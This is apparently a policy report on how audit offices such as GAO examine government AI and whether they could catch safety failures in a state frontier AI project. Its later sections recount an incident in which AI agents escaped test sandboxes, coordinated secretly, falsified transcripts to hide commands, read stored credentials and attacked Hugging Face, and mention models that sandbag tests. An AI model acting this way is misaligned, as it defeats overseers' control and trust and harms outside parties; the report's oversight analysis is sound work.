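GAO's specialist unit for testing agencies' computer security is a better example of auditors making technical discoveries. An auditor with permission can test an office network cheaply and stop if something goes wrong, whereas a proper test of a weapon may need a firing range, a trained crew and a vehicle that costs millions of pounds. In 2018, GAO relied on the Pentagon's testers even for weapons software.

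Auditors can still discover that a test is missing, which takes much less technical knowledge than running one. Before the Gulf War, an auditor could have asked how long anyone had run a Patriot without restarting it and whether the Army had ever used it against Scuds. The answers would have shown that nobody knew how the system behaved under those conditions, though they would not have revealed the rounding error. Similarly, GAO reported in 2018 that some weapons had never undergone a security test. Such a finding can be valuable before an accident if someone then pays for the test.

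GAO has no weapons, crews or firing ranges of its own, so it depends on the Pentagon's testers for evidence. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of new weapons under realistic conditions and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half, saying some of its work was redundant. The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own test organisations, but these belong to the services that want the weapons, and a smaller central office has fewer people to question a weak test plan or a favourable reading of the results. If the services test less thoroughly, GAO can report that evidence is missing but cannot run the tests itself.

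## How have auditors examined government AI so far?

GAO has audited AI with much the same evidence it uses for weapons, mainly plans, contracts, interviews and officials' answers to questionnaires. Most of the systems it has examined do one fairly narrow job, such as recognising a target in a photograph. By contrast, frontier models, which private companies develop and some agencies now use, are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

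### What governments run and what others propose

The Department of Defense had counted 378 AI "use cases" by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. A use case is a specific situation in which the department uses AI. One of the best known is Maven, which dates from 2017. It detects and identifies objects in images and video, and alerts analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Other use cases include automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which can carry out several steps of a task without a person directing each one. A single project may have several use cases, although news reports often refer to more than 300 Pentagon AI projects.

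The department wants many more AI systems. In January 2026 it issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force, with new timetables for development. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. By October the organisation supporting Maven was using the name Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

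The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, a civilian programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes its aim as building "the world's most powerful scientific platform". The platform will combine AI models, supercomputers and the national laboratories' data so that scientists can work faster on problems such as fusion energy, chip design and extracting critical minerals.

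Genesis applies AI to science, and there is no public evidence that it is a project to build a frontier model, so comparisons to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, are misleading. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a "Model Access Gateway" that gives researchers access to frontier models. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Both chambers of Congress, however, rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work in the department at about $468 million.

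Genesis could still create safety problems without developing its own model. In July 2026 it added a challenge to speed up the design of weapons components with AI agents, and the Department of Defense planned to contribute more than $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). An agent's mistake in a component's design could be dangerous even if the model is ordinary.

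GAO had apparently published no review of Genesis by November 2026, which is not surprising because the programme was only a year old and had announced most of its research awards that summer. One of the programme's attractions, quick access to models, could make a later audit harder. The department's demonstration video promised researchers that they could choose a model and start work with "no waiting on procurement". Auditors would normally look in a procurement file for proof that somebody had assessed a product before using it. If the department assesses each model once, before adding it to the gateway, it could keep equally good records of that assessment.

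A government-run developer of frontier AI is still only a proposal in the United States. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought have instead suggested shared ownership, modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s.

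The form of ownership would affect who could audit the developer. GAO has a right to federal agencies' records, so its access would be much clearer at a laboratory inside the Energy Department than at a company in which the government held shares. In Britain, a minority stake would probably not bring a company under section 7 of the National Audit Act, which applies to bodies funded mainly by public money.

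### Counting the systems

Auditors need to know which systems exist before they can choose what to examine. American civilian agencies have to keep inventories of their AI, and GAO has checked these inventories several times. In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Some of the inventories were incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the number of reported uses at 11 agencies had almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Some of that growth may come from better reporting.

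The Department of Defense does not have to keep the kind of AI inventory required of civilian agencies, but it compiled its own. GAO's 2022 report *Artificial Intelligence* found that this inventory left out classified activities, and criticised the department for having no high-level plan to deal with the limitations of its reporting.

This has partly changed. When GAO began an audit of AI purchases in October 2024, the department had a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, and officials went through it with the auditors. Unlike the auditor in the British Afghan case, GAO can therefore find at least some secret AI work without waiting for somebody to mention it.

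But the department still has no complete count. Officials told GAO that the figure of 378 came from data available in February 2026 and that the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The classified list and the later count come from different dates and may define AI activities differently, so comparing them does not show how fast the department's use of AI has grown. Special access programmes could also be missing from both.

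Britain has had similar trouble. In March 2024 the NAO reported that, of the 87 government bodies it surveyed, 37 percent had deployed AI and 70 percent were testing it or planning to use it. Its audit dealt mainly with the government's strategy and preparations. The government had also told departments to publish records of the algorithms they use in decisions that affect the public, but the Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 by January 2025. Those records covered a small part of the activity that the NAO's survey had found.

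### GAO's framework

GAO published a four-part framework for auditing AI in June 2021. The governance part covers whether an agency has set clear goals, assigned responsibility and planned for risks. The data part covers whether the information used to build and run the system is reliable and representative. The performance part covers whether the system produces results that fit its purpose, and the monitoring part covers whether it continues to do so. Each part lists practices the agency should follow, questions for auditors to ask and suggested evidence to collect.

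The 2021 text is still in use. GAO restated the text's main practices to Congress in September 2025 and linked to it in the August 2026 strategy for GAO's own use of AI (GAO, 2026).

GAO applied the data part of the framework when it audited an AI tool that the Department of Homeland Security used to detect personal information in material about cyber threats. The auditors asked where the data used to develop the tool had come from. Good evidence would have been a record of each source, how the developers obtained the data and what they had done to it. The department had not documented the sources, and officials said it had not assessed the data's reliability either. According to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, the department had fully carried out four of the 11 practices GAO examined, five to varying degrees, and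 the two concerning data sources and reliability not at all. GAO made eight recommendations.

The missing record matters because a model learns what personal information looks like from examples. If nearly all the examples contained American telephone numbers, the model might overlook foreign ones. But GAO's finding does not show that the tool missed anything, since the developers could have used excellent data and failed to record where they found it. To check, someone would have to run the tool on new material and count the personal details it missed.

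The framework has had some influence at the Pentagon. GAO had recommended that the department include the elements of a comprehensive strategy in its future AI plans. It closed the recommendation because the department's 2023 AI strategy included the framework's principles and its implementation guidance gave directions to the services and agencies. Those are reasonable grounds for judging a strategy complete, but they are little evidence of what the people building the systems do.

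### The European guide

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a more technical guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020 and have since updated it. In machine learning, a computer derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The guide covers project management, data, and the model's development and use in daily work.

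It covers, among other things, whether developers chose a suitable measure of performance. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to find fraudulent claims, and 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The model flags 300 claims, of which 120 are fraudulent. It has flagged 180 honest claims and missed 80 fraudulent ones, so it has classified 9,740 claims correctly and is 97.4 percent accurate. A model that flagged nothing would find no fraud but would be 98 percent accurate, because 9,800 of the claims are honest.

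An auditor who asked only for the accuracy figure would therefore prefer the useless model. Two other figures are more informative. The first model found 60 percent of the fraud, and 40 percent of the claims it flagged were fraudulent. To calculate these figures, the auditor needs the model's output for each claim and a reliable record of which claims were fraudulent. With the claimants' details, the auditor could also check whether the 180 people wrongly flagged came disproportionately from one group.

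This kind of work is much closer to a test than reading a policy is. It needs auditors who can handle data and code, but GAO has recently lost many of its information technology specialists. The agency must also have kept the model's answers.

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, one of the offices behind the guide, examined nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies. Three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The court chose algorithms that affected citizens, so we cannot infer from the result how many government algorithms in general would fail. The audit does show that an audit office can examine individual systems already in use, at least when they are fairly simple.

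### What the two methods leave out

Neither GAO's framework nor the European guide suits frontier models well. The framework and the guide's first edition appeared before ChatGPT, when a government AI system usually had a defined task. An auditor could check, for example, whether a fraud detector found fraud. A frontier model can write software, summarise intelligence reports and advise a chemist, and it may have abilities its developer has not thought to test. No single score measures its performance, and many requests have no agreed correct answer.

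The questions about data are also hard to apply to frontier models. A company trains such a model on an enormous quantity of text and other material, which it might not disclose to an agency that only buys access. GAO could report that the agency did not know where the data came from, but the same finding would probably apply to every such model.

The larger omission is that neither document gives auditors a procedure for finding out whether a model could break into computers without being told to, behave better during a test than afterwards, or help somebody make a biological weapon. An auditor could raise these questions under GAO's headings of risk management and monitoring, but would need another organisation's tests to answer them.

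### Ten AI systems at the Pentagon

GAO's most detailed audit of military AI so far is its October 2026 report. A Senate committee had asked GAO to review how the Department of Defense was carrying out its guidance on "responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum sets out six tenets, including governance, testing and staff training. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office.

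From 12 June to 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI use case each. The table gives the main answers, as EconoTimes and KJZZ report them.

| Subject | Answers about the ten use cases |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Will the system's outputs be monitored continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
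| Did its requirements match the responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Had the organisation taken any step on governance? | All ten had taken at least one |
| Had it set up oversight bodies in its guidance? | Nine had done so or begun |

A competent team developing a weapon should expect to find risks, so the six offices that had identified some are not necessarily a cause for concern. The four that had found none deserve at least as much attention, because it is unclear from the answers whether their systems were harmless, were at an early stage, or had not been examined very closely.

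The answers on monitoring are more troubling, because an AI system can become less accurate when conditions change. A target recognition system trained on pictures of vehicles in a desert may do badly in snow, and the crews using it may not notice if nobody checks its results. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were in their early stages. This may explain why some officials did not know, but monitoring is easier to plan early than to add once a system is in the field.

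GAO covered ten of the 378 use cases the department had counted, less than 3 percent, and warned that they could not show how widely its findings applied. The survey was more than a year old when GAO published the report, although the case summaries were current to March 2026. The officials had therefore answered before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy appeared, and they might answer differently now.

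EconoTimes, KJZZ and Military Times describe the survey, interviews with officials and the department's own records. None mentions GAO testing any of the ten systems. The published results are officials' statements about their own programmes. GAO could compare these statements with documents, but they do not establish how well a system works. In its 2018 audit of weapons' computer security, GAO at least read reports by testers who had tried to break in. GAO would have learned more about the safety of these ten systems from a similar comparison of their test reports than from answers to a questionnaire.

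### The office behind the guidance

GAO had firmer evidence about the department's management. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, also oversees responsible AI. Its records showed that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026, four years after the plan. Military Times reported that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

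The count of 29 does not measure how unsafe the department's AI is. One of the first lines of effort completed required each part of the department to name a lead, which is much easier than developing a reliable test. The seven empty posts are probably more serious, because three people can give little help to the teams behind 378 use cases. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being restructured.

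A council that discusses responsible AI across the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months. The council has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

The Pentagon's AI office has to speed up the department's use of AI and also check that the department uses it responsibly. GAO criticised a similar arrangement at the nuclear weapons plants in 1981, when the Energy Department was responsible for both production and safety. One difference is that the military services and the Pentagon's central testing office also examine new weapons, though the testing office is shrinking. In August 2025 the department moved the AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and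 Engineering, so it no longer reports directly to the Deputy Secretary.

The guidance also has little force. Czyz called the 2021 document "a memo" rather than a department instruction, though she said the department had signalled that its staff should follow it. The January strategy changed the emphasis of responsible AI by directing the department to use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. GAO cannot easily criticise officials for departing from tenets that were never binding, especially after the Secretary changed the priorities.

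This may explain why GAO presented its recommendations as a way to adopt AI faster. It argued that adequate staff would help the AI office reach its goal of accelerating AI across the department. The argument is sensible, since soldiers are more likely to use a system they trust. But it is weaker when a safety test would delay a system and the department has decided that delay is the greater danger.

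GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on older recommendations that it had agreed to but not completed. These recommendations include defining responsibilities for AI work and setting a timetable for identifying the department's AI workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce or which jobs required AI skills, and the recommendations from that audit were still open in September 2025.

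In September, before the report appeared, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events made them worry that agencies were putting rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

### Thirteen purchases

Governments buy most of their advanced AI from companies, so contracts are an important source of evidence. In 2023 GAO found that the Department of Defense had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, although many of its organisations were already acquiring it. To learn what the department should consider, GAO had asked 13 private companies how they acquired AI.

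GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies: four each by the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security, three by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and two by the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the purchases for variety, so the results do not represent federal AI purchases in general.

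How the auditors chose systems to examine shows why inventories matter. For the civilian agencies, they began with public lists and news reports, then asked officials whether there was a contract for each system. In one case, an agency's leaders suggested a recent system that was not on the public list. An outside researcher could have repeated the civilian search, but not the one for the Department of Defense, which required the classified list.

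GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. The White House budget office had told agencies to share these lessons through a common online collection, but agency officials said their policies did not require them to record them. An agency might therefore sign a contract without a clause on testing even after another agency had learned that it needed one. GAO recommended that all four change their policies, and all agreed. In July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation to the Department of Veterans Affairs as open.

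GAO's audit covered purchasing, so its recommendations would not fix a faulty model. They could still help safety indirectly, because the lessons GAO wanted agencies to share include contract terms on testing and data rights. In the F-35 programme, the government learned how expensive such rights become when it tries to buy them after signing the contract.

AI may make that problem worse. GAO noted that some agencies buy AI as a product, such as software, while others buy it as a service, where the company runs the system and supplies the results. An agency that buys the service may have little more than the contract, the bills and the answers. If the company changes the model, the agency may not be able to show an auditor which version gave a particular answer, unless the contract requires the company to keep that record and hand it over.

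## Could an audit office catch a safety failure in a state AI project?

The US government has no publicly known project to build frontier AI, so GAO has never audited one. A few authors have considered how such a project should be overseen, but most conclusions about auditing it have to be inferred from weapons, nuclear plants and intelligence agencies. Accidents at private AI companies in 2026 also show what auditors would look for. On this evidence, an audit office could catch failures that the project's own staff had already written down, if it gained access early enough, but it would probably miss a danger that nobody had noticed.

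*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) addresses the question most directly. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the American government has taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), without arguing that it should. She considers GAO and the inspectors general a "useful foundation" for auditing the project, and cites GAO's 2021 report on the Covid-19 vaccine development programme. But she doubts that either has the technical expertise to test how the project manages its risks. She would therefore add a special inspector general with technical staff, a team whose only job is to estimate risks, and a board of experts with legal power to forbid the training of a new model.

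*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper on government's use of AI in general, also recommends several layers of checking. Agencies would evaluate their own systems, GAO and the inspectors general would audit them from outside, and a central office, possibly in the White House budget office, would review the systems that matter most. The paper warns that auditors based inside an agency may share the blind spots of the people they check. This is a fair objection to Hastings-Woodhouse's risk team, which would sit inside the project. GAO is more independent but knows less about AI.

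### Three kinds of failure

The safety failure an audit office is most likely to catch is a missing or ignored procedure. Suppose a state laboratory requires a second team to approve any model before it gets access to the internet, and staff skip this step when they are busy. An auditor could find this out by asking for the rule and then for the approvals. GAO did much the same in 1981, when it counted nuclear facilities without an approved safety analysis.

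The auditor still has to check rules that bear on safety. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) identified 94 AI-related requirements that apply across the American government or affect it as a whole. One requires the General Services Administration to create an AI centre of excellence, but a laboratory could benefit from such a centre and still train a dangerous model.

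In other cases, a test produces an alarming result and nobody acts on it, as happened with the plutonium building at Mound and the Ajax vehicle. An auditor can catch this failure if the result is in the files and the auditor reads it before the accident. That depends partly on luck, because a large project has many worrying results and most of them do not lead to accidents.

The hardest failures to find come from a dangerous property of the model that nobody has detected. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research on models that can tell when they are being tested and may deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. An auditor would find the test reports on such a model reassuring. At most, the auditor could realistically discover that nobody had run a certain test, or that the test could not distinguish a safe model from one that was hiding something.

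### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

All three kinds of failure contributed to an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", a computer environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did so through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI had made available to them.

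The table combines the dates from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and the internet |
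| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. The staff on call trace it to a hacking test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory. OpenAI investigates, tightens security and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
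| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and tells the public |

Many agents shared the same password for Artifactory, which was one weakness in OpenAI's procedures. A team had also seen the message board in May, and the staff on call on 27 June knew about it but let the test continue. That was a bad decision in hindsight, though it is easy to dismiss a hacking alert during a test that involves hacking. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the board or its significance. The company is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

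OpenAI had not detected the model's growing tendency to probe the company's systems and contact other agents without permission. After the attack, OpenAI searched the agents' written reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the model, and found that both behaviours had become more common during the run. The evidence had existed for weeks, but nobody had looked for it this way.

OpenAI's accident was unusually large but not unique. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

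To prevent such an accident in a state project, an auditor would have to know that the project existed, gain access to it, find test results, understand them, finish in time and tell someone who could act. If these six steps were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of success, all would succeed about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). The steps are not independent, since a project whose managers welcome auditors probably also keeps good records, but failure at any one of them could make the rest useless.

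### Would the auditor know that the project exists?

A frontier AI project needs large data centres, a lot of electricity and billions of dollars, so it would be hard to hide completely from government auditors, but a single model is much easier to hide. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used, according to CyberScoop. An auditor working from a list of OpenAI's products would not have known it existed.

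Congress could deal with this by requiring GAO to audit the project every year, as it does for the F-35's upkeep, and by requiring the project to notify GAO of each large training run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar rule for reports inside the project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. The reports would go to the project's leaders, internal auditors and risk team, and sending GAO a copy would take little extra work.

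A threshold based on size would probably have covered OpenAI's research model, which was comparable in scale to its released model GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would miss a smaller model with an unusual and dangerous ability. A list of every large training run would also be valuable to foreign spies, and an annual audit would occupy some of GAO's few AI specialists even when they had more urgent work.

### Would the auditor get in?

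A lack of clearances need not prevent GAO from auditing the project. In March 2008, 1,000 of its 3,153 employees held Top Secret clearances, according to FAS. GAO would have a clear legal right to the project's records if it were an ordinary Energy Department programme.

But the President could treat the project as an intelligence activity, perhaps because the model analysed intercepted messages or broke into foreign computers. FAS (2010) quotes the FBI as telling a senator that the intelligence agencies had long declined to take part in GAO reviews of "intelligence activities, programs, capabilities, and operational functions". Those categories would cover most of what an auditor would want to know about a frontier model. In *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence*, Aftergood (2006) quotes a GAO official as saying that one of the two intelligence committees would have to sponsor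 such work. Without that sponsorship, GAO might not even ask to review the project.

The simplest remedy is for the law that creates the project to give GAO access regardless of the project's classification. GAO would also need AI specialists with the right clearances before any dispute began, because background checks may take too long after a warning. Some of these specialists could work at the laboratory permanently, as GAO's auditors did at the National Security Agency.

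Audit staff on site would have had the best chance of spotting the trouble at OpenAI. If they had received the company's security alerts, they could have asked about the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. They might also have heard about the team that had seen it in May, and might then have connected the two observations.

The arrangement has drawbacks, starting with the risk that each extra person with access could leak secrets. Auditors who spend years beside the same engineers may also begin to share their assumptions, and if GAO rotated its auditors to prevent this, it would lose knowledge each time. An auditor on 27 June might have accepted the judgement of the security staff, who knew far more about the system.

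### Would there be tests, and records of them?

Auditors depend heavily on tests that other people have run, and AI projects can keep much better records of these tests than most weapons programmes can. A computer can save every action an agent takes and the reasoning it writes along the way. After the attack, OpenAI gave such records to two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they estimated covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board in the week they examined.

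Some of the records were false, because the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The examples were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Axios reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. An auditor of a project like this would have to consider whether the AI had altered the records, a risk that did not arise with the Ajax vehicle.

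The project should therefore store transcripts and test results where its agents cannot reach them. It should also decide before training which tests it will run, so that an auditor can see which are missing. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests fixed checkpoints before training, after the first stage of training, before staff use the model, and before it gets access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its next use. The auditor could then examine each safety case and check whether it was ready by its checkpoint.

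This would slow the project and create a large archive of secrets to protect. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and she concludes that the project would probably have to pause. That follows from her argument, but a government that had started the project to get ahead of China would find it very hard to accept.

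### Could the auditor understand the results?

Some of the warning signs at OpenAI took little technical knowledge to spot. The hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR reports that the test's designers thought 30 to 40 percent of the target programs might be impossible to break into by the permitted method. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An auditor could have asked what an agent does when it cannot succeed, just as one could have asked how long anyone had run a Patriot without restarting it.

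The agents' records were much harder to understand. Their messages were strings of abbreviations, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The investigators could not read them all in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of the material. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied about what it found.

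METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in those six days. At the same daily rate, an audit office working 250 days a year would need almost $17 million of credits a year, about 2 percent of the $860 million that GAO requested for fiscal year 2027. GAO could probably afford this for one very important project. It would have more trouble finding a model from outside the audited laboratory that it trusted to read secret transcripts.

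GAO could also hire more people who understand AI. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that few people know both AI and auditing, and that many of the best candidates might already be working for the project. GAO would have to compete with the salaries at AI companies. Nextgov reports that GAO's inspector general has examined how long the agency's hiring takes.

Auditing AI may also be getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier AI developers. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), she says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is becoming harder to explain. An audit office that hired good specialists today could still fall behind.

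A separate technical regulator could run the tests, and GAO could then audit the regulator. This seems more promising than turning GAO's auditors into AI researchers. The nuclear safety board is a useful precedent because its experts found a design problem at Savannah River that GAO's audit of costs and schedules did not address.

But a regulator inside the government may not stay independent. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence was meant to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the President were also responsible for the AI project, the regulator would be under the person whose project it had to check. A review office in the White House budget office would have the same weakness.

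Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have more power than the nuclear safety board, because the project could not take its riskiest steps without a large majority of the board's votes. The weapons plants kept running when the nuclear board lost most of its members, but the AI project might have to stop if the same happened to its board. The President would therefore have a good reason to fill empty seats, but also a reason to choose people who would vote yes.

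### Would the audit finish in time?

GAO's recent audits of the F-35, of DOGE and of AI purchases each took about 18 months, and AI can change a great deal in that time. Progress in AI is often measured by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times during an 18-month audit, which is about a 23-fold increase. A system that could do two-hour tasks when the auditors began could do tasks of about 45 hours, more than a working week, by the time they published.

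The four-month rate is very uncertain. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives doubling times of seven months for AI's abilities in software development and five months in cybersecurity. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate. The three-month figure is a hypothetical faster case.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in one month |
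|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 64-fold | 26% |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23-fold | 19% |
| 5 months | 3.6 | 12-fold | 15% |
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6-fold | 10% |

Nobody knows whether any of these rates will continue for another 18 months, and a 23-fold increase in task length does not make a system 23 times as dangerous. But even at the slowest rate, the auditors would publish findings about a system much weaker than the one in use.

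In May and June, OpenAI began the training runs that produced the model that attacked Hugging Face. It locked the model away in July, after discovering the attack. A normal audit takes much longer than that. Under GAO's ordinary protocols, an agency can take 14 days to hold the first meeting and up to 30 days to comment on the draft report. Those two steps could use up 44 of the 46 days between 26 May, when AI agents first reached the internet, and the start of the attack.

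An audit of how a laboratory is run stays useful for longer than an audit of one model. In 2022 the NAO reported that warnings about Ajax were not reaching senior people, and they were still not reaching them when soldiers became ill in 2025. A similar weakness at an AI laboratory could easily outlast several of its models.

Auditors can also report in much less than 18 months. The NAO reported on the secret Afghan scheme less than two months after the court lifted its order, and METR published 28 days after agreeing on terms with OpenAI. GAO could combine an annual audit of the laboratory's management with short reports at each checkpoint and after each serious incident.

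Auditors who publish quickly are more likely to make mistakes. METR had only about 285 transcripts during its first two visits. OpenAI provided almost 1,200 on the third, some of them duplicates, and METR then expanded and revised its report considerably. An auditor who had published after the first visit would have given a less complete account, and the laboratory could have used any errors to discredit the rest of the report.

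### Could the auditor warn someone with the power to act?

GAO cannot stop a training run, so its warning has to reach someone who can. Congress will probably be more willing to listen from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic majorities have promised to investigate AI companies. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to look into the causes of AI incidents as they happen.

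It is less clear which committee should receive a secret warning. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, argues for a single committee drawn from both houses. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select committee to protect their own responsibilities. Without a joint committee, GAO might have to send its warning to several committees, each responsible for only part of the project.

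Congress would also struggle to overrule a President who wanted to continue. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Congress has more power over a state project than over a company because it can cut the project's funding, as the Senate intelligence committee did with the Space Radar satellite. But a budget cut takes months, and a dangerous training run may need to be stopped the same day.

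Someone inside the project therefore needs the power to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff pause a training run, with more senior approval needed to keep it paused. She also proposes sending emergency reports through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to pass urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one.

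A faster channel would not have helped OpenAI on 27 June, because nobody thought there was an emergency to report. Mandatory reporting has a similar limit, because its usefulness depends largely on what the law counts as an incident. Fist and colleagues describe a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would give AI developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving internal models. If the 72 hours had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company told the public. If they had started on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack.

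Congress could give GAO a similar duty to act quickly. If GAO staff found a serious danger, they would send a short classified warning to a few named legislators and to the head of the project. The project head would have to reply in writing within days, much as the Energy Secretary already has to answer the nuclear safety board by a deadline. The warnings might leak, and some would be false alarms that delayed the project and made people less likely to believe the next warning. Legislators who received a true warning could not discuss it in public, so they would have to persuade the President privately or put conditions on the next budget.

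### Would state ownership have helped?

To learn of the danger before 11 July, an auditor at OpenAI would have needed to know about the internal research model, receive the security alerts and have access to the team that saw the message board in May. No outside auditor had any of this. METR came in at the end of July because OpenAI invited it.

In a state laboratory, GAO would not need an invitation and could choose its own questions. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered, and METR agreed not to examine whether the safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI had responded. METR's report therefore cannot explain why nobody stopped the tests, which an auditor would probably want to know first. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general terms of the work.

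METR wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and that the report identified any important omissions. It also admitted that it knew while editing that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A body with a legal right of access has much less reason to worry about this. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study the training data.

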